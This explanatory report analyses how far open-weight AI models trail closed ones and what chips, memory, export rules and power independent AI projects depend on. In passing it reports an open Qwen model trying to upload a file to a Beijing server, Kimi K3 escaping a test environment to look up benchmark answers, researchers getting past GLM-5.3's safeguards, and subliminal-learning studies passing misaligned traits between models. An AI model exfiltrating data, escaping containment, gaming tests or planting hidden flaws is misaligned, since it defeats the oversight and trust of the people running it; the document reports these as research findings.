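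A phone mesh also could not replace search engines, video services or online banking for a whole city. These services answer millions of requests at once from large data centres, and most users are too far from those centres to reach them in a few hops. A well-built community network could offer local versions, as SNET did, as long as its opponent left the antennas in place.

Carrying large files by hand can be faster than sending them over a network. A person who takes a 500-gigabyte drive across a city in an hour moves data at about 1.1 gigabits per second, slightly faster than the fibre link in the table. Cubans have done this for years with the *paquete semanal*, a weekly collection of films, programmes and software that couriers distribute on hard drives. People could spread open-weight models the same way even with every network down, though they would still need computers to run them.

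## How far behind open-weight models are and what they depend on

People with no working network could still pass an open-weight model around on a hard drive. How much it would help them depends on how it compares with the AI their opponents have. By one measure, the best open-weight model in early December 2026 was about three months behind the best public closed model. Other measures from the same year range from just over three months to ten months, and none of them includes models that leading companies have not released.

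### Turning test scores into months

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag using the Progress Index, a scale on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compares models over time. An open-weight model's lag is the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

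The lag then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. By 3 December it was 93 days, and Claude Fable 5.2 had moved the closed frontier to 368. Lags measured on release days therefore understate how far behind open models usually are. If a new open model comes out every 90 days and is 64 days behind at release, users of the latest one are 109 days behind on average.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months in an earlier study covering 2023 to October 2025. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. For each day, it took the best open model and counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index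 many times from random samples of the test results, and treated the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

The lag rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. K2.6 had not caught up under this stricter rule, but the two can count as level under the looser one because the margins of error on both scores are several points wide.

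Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) starts from the length of tasks that models can do. METR, a research non-profit, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Mozilla found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could, and that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models. The conversion is:

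lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio) = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

The length doubled every 3.9 months for open models, so the gap would close in about 11 months if both trends held. Such forecasts are risky. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* based its prediction on the shrinking gap on another Artificial Analysis index, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

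The other index, the Intelligence Index, gives a lag similar to Raschka's. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The index's tests are hard for today's models, so older models score close together near the bottom and their ranking is unreliable. *how far do open weights trail the frontier* prefers Epoch's index for this kind of comparison because its statistical method estimates each test's difficulty along with each model's ability.

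A more serious problem is that developers can tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch also thinks open models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones.

| Measure | Period | Lag of the best open model |
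|---|---|---|
| Progress Index (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the strict rule |
| Task length (Mozilla) | September 2026 edition | 4.4 months |
| Private tests (LessWrong post) | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

People defending a network would face problems that no developer had prepared for, so the private tests are probably the better guide for them.

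### Models that only the leader has

All these methods compare open models with closed ones that outsiders can test. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that both companies had far more powerful models internally. More than two dozen people described the companies' internal debates, and many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely.

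The true lag is the public lag plus the leader's private head start. If the leader's unreleased models are three months ahead of its public ones, a public lag of 93 days means a true lag of about six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how long the head start is, and it may differ from one skill to another.

These measurements would also become misleading if the leader stopped releasing models. Open models would catch up with its last public model, and the published lag would shrink to zero while the real lag grew. A falling lag is reassuring only as long as the leading companies keep selling their best models.

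### The gap in hacking skills

The lag in hacking matters most for the exposure window, the time when a leader can use flaws that defenders haven't yet found and fixed. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, built a version of Epoch's index from security tests alone. The best open model on it was GLM-5.3, released by the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu) in August 2026. AISI found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). With a lag of six and a half months and a month to install fixes, defenders would be exposed for seven and a half months, even if the leader had no better model in private.

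GLM-5.3 can nonetheless build complete working attacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) compares it with Mythos Preview, the first model that could do this, which Anthropic had announced less than six months earlier. Using simple techniques, the researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but they acknowledge that the model can also help people secure their systems. Weak safeguards even help a volunteer who is testing their own network, because a model that refuses to attack it cannot show them where it is vulnerable.

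Criminals get the same help. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in their code but not yet sent them to users. Many alternative networks also develop their software in public, so they have the same gap between publishing a fix and delivering it.

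### A few companies supply the frontier

Most of the best open models come from a handful of Chinese companies. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of key releases. Six of the eight from 2023 and 2024 came from Meta or the French company Mistral, and the other two came from DeepSeek. Of the ten since January 2025, nine came from five Chinese companies, including four from Z.ai, and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss.

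American companies have since published more. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, and Raschka ranks it as the best American open model. It scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before 3 December. If the Chinese companies stopped publishing, people could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but new ones would have to come from developers about three months further behind.

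A company can quickly stop releasing the weights of its largest models, as Alibaba did in 2026. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), an article on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, was the first of Alibaba's largest "Max" models with public weights. Its successor, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November and is available only through Alibaba's own services, though Alibaba promised open weights for smaller models in the series. Stan (2026) says in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens for Qwen4-Max (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

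Moonshot, by contrast, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that until then "open-weight" described only an intention. Moonshot kept its promise, but users could not have forced it to.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term prospects of open models depend more on economics than on ability. Free weights can win customers for a company that is behind, but once its model is as good as its rivals', it may earn more by selling access. Governments can also intervene. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in summer 2026 and decided against one. The Chinese companies also need chips, and American export rules affect how many they can get.

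### Removing attack skills before release

Even a company that publishes its weights decides what the model can do. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training because anyone would be able to download the result. It also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

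| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. This matters to defenders because showing that a flaw is exploitable helps developers decide what to fix first. But the loss is much smaller than the gain over K3, and defenders could use DeepSeek's open model instead. Attackers could use it too, which limits how much the cuts improved safety.

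Defenders would be at greater risk if every open developer removed much of the security data from its training set while the leader removed none. Open models would then be further behind in security than in general ability, for reasons unrelated to talent or chips. Alibaba tried to avoid this with Qwen4-Max by removing data about attacks and keeping data about finding and repairing flaws. But attack and defense skills overlap, and outsiders cannot check how well Alibaba separated them because it has not published the weights.

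Anyone who has downloaded a model can retrain it to restore some of what its developer removed, if they have suitable examples, enough chips, and people who know how to do it.

### What can't be recalled and what can stop

Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. An opponent could delete copies from public websites and break into computers that hold them, but it would struggle to reach copies on offline drives. Copies of K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max will therefore probably survive whatever their makers decide.

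Developers can stop releasing new open-weight models at any time. If nobody published a better one after K3.1 Pro, and closed models kept improving, K3.1 Pro's lag behind them would grow from 93 days on 3 December 2026 to 458 days, or about 15 months, a year later. It would still write software and answer questions as well as before. But it would lack information about later events unless users supplied it, and it would face attacks from models several generations newer.

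Users could continue training the old model, but they could not rebuild it from scratch. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The Allen Institute for AI and a few other groups do publish their data and code along with the weights. None of their models is in Lambert's timeline of key releases, so a community that wanted a fully reproducible model would have to accept a weaker one.

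### The hardware for a trillion parameters

A downloaded model is useless without a machine that can hold it. The size of the file in bytes is the number of parameters, or weights, multiplied by the bits used to store each one and divided by 8. Developers often train with 16 bits per parameter, which would make a trillion-parameter model 2,000 gigabytes. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits usually costs some accuracy and reduces the file to:

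10¹² × 4 / 8 = 5 × 10¹¹ bytes = 500 gigabytes

A common type of accelerator, the specialised chip that runs such models, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Holding 500 gigabytes of weights therefore takes at least seven accelerators. The model also needs memory for the text of each conversation, so a standard server with eight accelerators is a realistic minimum, though the best open models are larger.

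| Model | Parameters | Size at 4 bits | 80 GB accelerators for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 |

K3.1 Pro is about the same size as K3 because Moonshot made it by training K3 further. A university or medium-sized company could afford to run it, but few households could.

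A slower and cheaper option is a server with enough ordinary memory to store the whole model. These models use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.8-Max uses about 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion, so the server would read only 47.5 gigabytes per token. If its memory delivers 400 gigabytes per second, it can produce about eight tokens per second, which is fast enough for one person reading the answers. At that speed, an AI agent that had to write a million tokens while searching a network for flaws would need about 35 hours, and the attacker could have thousands of agents running much faster.

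### Learning from the leader's answers

Open models may also depend on the leader for part of their ability. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. They might send the stronger model a million programming questions and train their own to reproduce the answers. This takes much less compute than finding good answers by trial and error.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and it is unclear how much the exchanges improved the models. Published research and better training methods also help followers. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about an eleventh of the computing used for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier.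 Kimi K2.5's index score was only two points lower. Epoch labels the GPT-5 computing figure speculative, but the comparison suggests that, whatever the reason, following takes far less computing than leading.

A leader can reduce that advantage by closing suspicious accounts or keeping its best models internal. The lag of three or four months was measured while Claude and GPT were on sale to almost anyone, so it may not predict how fast others could follow a leader that stopped selling access.

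A hostile leader might prefer to keep answering a rival's questions. If it recognised them, it could send back code with subtle flaws or leave out the best methods. The rival could catch some of this by testing the code and comparing answers from several models, but a much more capable system would be better than its customers at predicting which errors were hard to find.

### Whether a copy inherits hidden traits

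The answers might carry something harmful even if each one looked harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list and trained a "student" model on the rest. When the animal was the owl, the student named it as its favourite animal in over 60 percent of answers, up from 12 percent, although the lists contained no mention of owls.

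The same method transmitted worse traits. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers on other subjects. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the teacher's lists. The student trained on these lists still gave harmful answers to about 10 percent of ordinary questions, while students of a normal teacher almost never did.

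The trait passed on reliably only when teacher and student came from the same base model. For example, numbers generated by a small GPT-4.1 model affected another copy of that model but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also affected each other, apparently because both started training from the same initial weights.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ as it acquires a trait. Let J describe how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step towards those outputs changes the student's weights by

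δ = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

Δ · δ = η|JΔ|²

This is never negative, so copying the teacher on any subject moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at worst sideways. The calculation gives no such guarantee if the student starts from different weights, because the same change in weights would have a different effect in each model.

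*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general the effect is. LoRA is a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. If the effect comes from LoRA, as the title claims, developers who retrain all of a model's weights face less risk from it. According to the paper, other researchers have also found the effect in Google's small Gemma model, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Outsiders therefore can't check whether LoRA explains the results for GPT models, where the effect was most reliable.

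For now, a company that trains its own base model on Claude's answers seems fairly safe from traits hidden in this way. A small project that downloads a Qwen model and trains it on the answers of a larger Qwen model may be less safe, depending on whether the two share initial weights. Traits visible in the answers, such as repeatedly recommending weak encryption, pass from teacher to student between any two models.

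Open models can also misbehave in ways that don't come from a teacher model. Stan reports that the Canadian company Cohere claims an open Qwen model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. People who run open models themselves can at least disconnect them from the internet and record what they attempt, which customers of a closed service cannot do.

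### Training on scattered machines

A community that wanted to stop depending on these companies would have to train its own models. The usual method requires thousands of chips in one place, because the chips combine their updates after every training step. At 16 bits, the updates for a 72-billion-parameter model total 144 gigabytes, which would take about 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Over a run of 100,000 steps, communication alone would take more than three and a half years.

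DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, greatly reduces this communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, and the sites then average their changes. In tests, eight groups of machines communicated 500 times less than usual and got equally good results. With an exchange every 500 steps, the run above would need 200 exchanges and about 64 hours of communication. The original experiments used small models, but later projects have applied the idea to much larger ones.

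The American company Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1 in November 2024, using up to 112 Nvidia H100 accelerators on three continents. Nous Research, another American company, announced a larger model, Consilience, in May 2025. The Templar project, which pays contributors in cryptocurrency, finished Covenant-72B in March 2026, one of the largest runs of this kind with published details. Each run needs roughly 6 calculations per parameter for every training token. The last column compares each run's total with Epoch's speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations for Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025.

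| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Calculations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 times as many |
| Consilience (as planned) | 40 billion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 100 times as many |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,100 times as many |

Covenant-72B used somewhat less training compute than Meta's Llama 2-70B, released in July 2023, and about a twelfth as much as Kimi K2.5. Frontier models since Grok 4 have presumably used more than it did, so the gap is probably wider than the table shows.

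Projections of the compute gap between decentralized and frontier training depend on where the trend starts. An Epoch analysis from December 2025 found that the compute used in decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier runs. At those rates, a 1,000-fold gap would close in five years. But the early decentralized runs were tiny experiments, so fast growth was easy. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, compute grew 8-fold in 16 months, or a little under 5-fold a year. At that rate, the gap would stay about the same.

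In November 2025, Prime Intellect used a single cluster of 512 accelerators for INTELLECT-3, which it built on an open model from Z.ai. Further training of an existing model takes far less computing than training a new one, so it is the cheapest option for an independent project, as long as other developers keep publishing their models.

Training spread across many sites would also be vulnerable to a hostile leader. The sites have to find each other and exchange large files for weeks, which makes them visible to whoever controls the networks between them. A project that accepts updates from strangers has to reject harmful ones. Templar scores each contribution by how much it improves the model on test data, but a capable attacker could submit updates that improve the score while adding a hidden weakness.

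## Supply figures for chips, memory and electricity

A community can keep an open-weight model indefinitely, but it needs accelerators to run the model and many more to train a better one. At several stages of accelerator production, one to three companies supply nearly the whole world, and five American companies own most of the finished chips. China has tried to build a separate supply chain with more money and engineers than almost any other independent project could find, and it is still about four years behind.

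### From design to socket

The American company Nvidia designs most accelerators. It has no chip factories, so it sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for others. TSMC prints the circuits onto discs of silicon with light, a process called lithography. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes machines that can print with it.

The processor also needs memory that can deliver a model's weights quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with stacks of memory chips placed right next to the processor. TSMC usually mounts the two on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. Other companies then build the accelerators into servers, and a data centre operator connects them to power, cooling and a network.

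| Stage | Main suppliers | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | All of it |
| Making chips for other companies | TSMC | 70% of revenue in 2025, more for the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all, with SK Hynix over half in 2025 |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | At most four-fifths of computing power |
| Ownership of AI computing power | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle | 71% at the end of 2025 |

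Nvidia's maximum share of AI computing power can be estimated from figures for Google, which designs its own accelerators, called TPUs. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and that TPUs provide around three-quarters of Google's holdings. Google's TPUs therefore make up about 19 percent of the total, which leaves at most about 81 percent for Nvidia.

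The TPU is probably the most successful alternative to Nvidia's designs, but it frees Google from only one of the chokepoints. TSMC makes both companies' chips, and both need the same kind of memory. A new designer with less money than Google would have to wait for the same manufacturing capacity and memory, and a new factory would take years to build.

### Who owns the finished chips

The five largest owners increased their share of AI computing power from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The data do not cover every owner, so the exact share is uncertain. Even the leading AI developers mostly rent their computing power, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these large companies for it.

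This dependence could help people stop a misaligned system, because the data centre's owner can switch the system off if it has not spread elsewhere. The dependence is dangerous if a small group captures the system and the owner belongs to that group. An independent project that rents its chips could then lose them without being attacked, because the owner could cancel the contract.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia accelerator that researchers use as a unit. The 29 percent outside the big five would then equal about 4.4 million H100s, which is still a lot. But that capacity is split among Chinese companies, governments, smaller cloud providers and many others, who would have to cooperate to use it together.

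Most of the chips are also in one country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 percent of the computing power delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. The largest sites are easy to list, and Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counts just over 60 running or under construction, three of them in China. Together they amount to about 27 percent of the computing power in use worldwide, though this overstates their current share because some are unfinished. An opponent would have to find far more sites to destroy or seize the rest.

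### China's separate supply chain

China's industry ministry wants the country to have 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, with planned investment of $532 billion over five years, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. If the target refers to calculations with 16-bit numbers, it equals the capacity of about 10 million H100s, or two-thirds of what the world had in January 2026.

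The planned investment averages $106 billion a year. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reports expected spending by large technology companies of $745 billion in 2026 alone, about seven times as much. The two figures may not cover the same things, since one comes from a national plan and the other from companies that build worldwide, but the gap is too large for differences in coverage to explain.

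Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is further behind in output than in spending. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate the gap for 2026:

- Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips, a quarter of Nvidia's roughly 6 million.
- Its main chip, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100.
- Its total output of computing power will therefore be roughly 25 times smaller.

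Such comparisons are rough because a chip's relative speed depends on the kind of arithmetic. A later Epoch article rates Huawei's older 910C at 0.76 of an H100, higher than the rating for the newer 950. Huawei would still be far behind even if the comparisons were off by that much.

Most of the quality gap comes from manufacturing. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot fit as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can, because American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Somala and Bye do not expect China to produce its own before 2030. In the meantime, Huawei can make larger chips, which are more expensive and more likely to have defects, or redesign its chips for the less precise arithmetic that AI increasingly uses. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, but its AI chips will not use this method until 2030, about two years after Nvidia is expected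 to stack denser layers.

Huawei also tries to compensate by connecting more chips. Its planned systems link 8,192 of them, while Nvidia's fastest connections join 72 in a single rack. The Huawei chips cannot all communicate at full speed, so nearby chips get faster links than distant ones. Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will probably still be about four years behind in 2030, in both chip performance and total output.

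Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that its working chips have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much. Hart mentions a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer chips at another site in the region. At half an H100 each, these chips would roughly match Horinger's computing power and use more than a tenth of Huawei's output for the year.

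China does not seem short of electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how a vast expansion of China's power supply could help it narrow the gap with the US in AI. Plentiful power lets a country tolerate inefficient chips, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

China also still imports chips. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing them case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The H200 has about the same computing speed as the H100, so one imported chip matches two of Huawei's newest. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the conditions, which include limiting exports to half of the computing power that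 American customers receive and requiring sellers to report certain remote users. Hart adds that Chinese buyers have avoided American chips even where licences exist, so the separation is partly China's own choice.

The best Chinese models are only months behind American ones, although Chinese chips are years behind. Efficient training explains some of this, but Chinese developers have also relied on American chips. Their experience is therefore good evidence that a follower can build strong models with fewer resources, but much weaker evidence that it could do so on its own hardware.

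### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them by renting them in other countries over the internet. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre.

Earlier American rules dealt mainly with where a chip went and who received it. In May 2026 the Commerce Department said it would also require licences for advanced chips going to Chinese companies' foreign offices and subsidiaries. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, and it did not cut off maintenance.

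The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 goes further. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

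"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, so the limit is:

12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s

A company that stayed just below the limit could still match the training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, roughly 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, in seven to eight months if its chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed. It could not avoid the limit by renting 760 chips in each of several connected buildings, because the rule counts data centres that share their work as one.

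Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If every release started 64 days behind the closed frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, users of its open models would be on average about five months behind with a release every six months, and about eight months behind with one every year. The effect could be larger, because Moonshot's releases might also start further behind if it had fewer chips.

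The estimate comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and it describes a complete loss of access, whereas the rule still allows licences. The Business Times also reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new rule could delay the model to early 2027 or later. But Z.ai released GLM-5.4 that month, and says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match others three or four times its size. The restrictions may slow Chinese developers less than expected if they keep finding such savings.

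Other customers may benefit at first. Data centre operators in Asia have been looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19. An independent project in a country that the rule does not target could therefore rent a little more cheaply. But the rule also shows that a government can cut off a whole category of customers in other countries' data centres. If a small group captured that government, it could extend the rule to anyone.

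### Controls inside the chip

Existing controls rely mostly on paperwork. Exporters file licence applications, check their customers and promise to report changes, so a determined smuggler can lie. Several proposals would instead collect evidence from the chip itself.

One is a location check. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key that its maker stored inside, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Light covers about 200 kilometres of glass fibre per millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres. Delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but its owner cannot make it seem closer without copying the key.

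Nvidia announced optional software of this kind in December 2025, which customers can install to monitor their chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for exported chips. Nvidia says it has never built in a way to disable its chips remotely, and it opposes doing so, partly because hackers could exploit a hidden switch.

A location check only reports where a chip is. A licence lock would stop the chip, or slow it down, unless it regularly received a signed message allowing it to continue. Such a lock could effectively enforce a treaty on AI, but whoever held the signing key could use it just as effectively to shut down every rival. Accelerators already accept updates to their built-in software only if the manufacturer has signed them, so the manufacturer might be able to add a lock later to any chip whose owner installs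 updates.

Buterin tried to solve this problem in his proposal for a worldwide "soft pause". Large AI machines would need signatures from three international bodies every week, and the same signatures would unlock every machine, so nobody could switch off a rival's chips and keep their own running. This protects against an ordinary attempt to seize the mechanism, but a leader who could make chips without the lock, or find a flaw in it, would be exempt. People building an alternative might therefore prefer older accelerators that predate such controls, even though they are slower and closer to wearing out.

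### How demand alone can price others out

The memory shortage of 2026 shows that a dominant industry can deprive others of hardware without intending to. The three companies that make HBM also make most of the ordinary memory in phones and computers. Production for AI takes up factory space that could have been used to make memory for those devices, so as AI companies buy more, less is left for everyone else and the price of phones and computers rises.

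Parallel infrastructure relies heavily on cheap phones, which mesh apps need in large numbers, and on servers with enough ordinary memory to run a large model slowly. Higher prices do not stop existing devices from working, but they make replacing them harder. Higher prices also affect hobbyists and poor communities much more than the companies that caused the shortage, because those companies can sign contracts years ahead.

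### What happens to a stock that nobody replenishes

Suppose an independent group keeps its accelerators but can no longer buy more. Some will fail each year, while the rest of the world continues to install new ones.

Meta's report on training its Llama 3 model in 2024 gives a failure rate for hard-working chips. During 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faulty accelerators caused 148 interruptions and faults in their memory caused another 72. If each interruption meant a lost chip, the yearly rate would be:

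(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 9%

This probably overstates permanent losses, because technicians can restart or repair some chips. It may understate later losses, because all these chips were fairly new and a group without a supply of spare parts would also lose machines to broken fans, power units and network switches.

Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That average includes an exceptional surge in 2023. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, growth in the total should gradually approach the same rate.

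With growth g and failure rate f, the gap between the world's stock and the group's is multiplied after t years by:

(g / (1 − f))ᵗ

| Years without new chips | Chips still working | Gap multiplied by, at 2.5-fold growth | At 3.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 21 | 48 |
| 5 | 62% | 156 | 627 |

Even if no chips broke, the gap would grow 16-fold in three years at the lower growth rate. Better maintenance would keep the group's services running longer, but it would hardly affect the group's position relative to the leader.

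The surviving chips could still be very useful. A group with 1 percent of the world's capacity in January 2026 would have the equivalent of 150,000 H100s. After five years it would have about 94,000 left, more than Cottier and Bye's central estimate for Horinger today. In groups of eight, these could run almost 12,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model, enough to give many people an AI assistant, write software and check for flaws, but the group's opponent would have vastly more computers. A small community might start with only a few dozen accelerators and would have to worry about failures much sooner.

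### Power

Accelerators use so much electricity that an opponent may be able to find them by their power supply or turn them off through the grid. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators, because the servers, network and cooling also use electricity. An H100 is rated at 700 watts. The table also doubles the rated power for smaller installations, except the household computer, which is listed at a typical 0.5 kilowatts. The last column assumes that solar panels produce 13 percent of their maximum output on average, as they might in a temperate climate.

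| Installation | Accelerators | Power | Solar panels to run it continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household computer with a small model | 1 graphics card | 0.5 kW | 4 kW, an ordinary roof |
| Server for a trillion-parameter model | 8 H100s | 11 kW | 86 kW, a large barn roof |
| Small training cluster | 512 H100s | 720 kW | 5.5 MW, several hectares |
| Colossus 2 | About 450,000 newer chips | About 1 GW | 8 GW, roughly 80 square kilometres |

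The figure for Colossus 2 is an estimate. Its computing power equals about 1.1 million H100s, and Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips each have the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. If the site used only those two chips, it would need about 450,000 of them and between 0.9 and 1.3 gigawatts of power. The Decoder compares 10 gigawatts to twice New York City's consumption, so the site would use around a fifth as much electricity as the city.

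A household can power its own small model with solar panels and batteries for the night. A village or university could power a server the same way and switch it off in bad weather. A small cluster needs more power, which could come from a hydroelectric plant, a large wind turbine with backup, or a factory's own generators. A frontier data centre needs an industrial power plant or a major grid connection.

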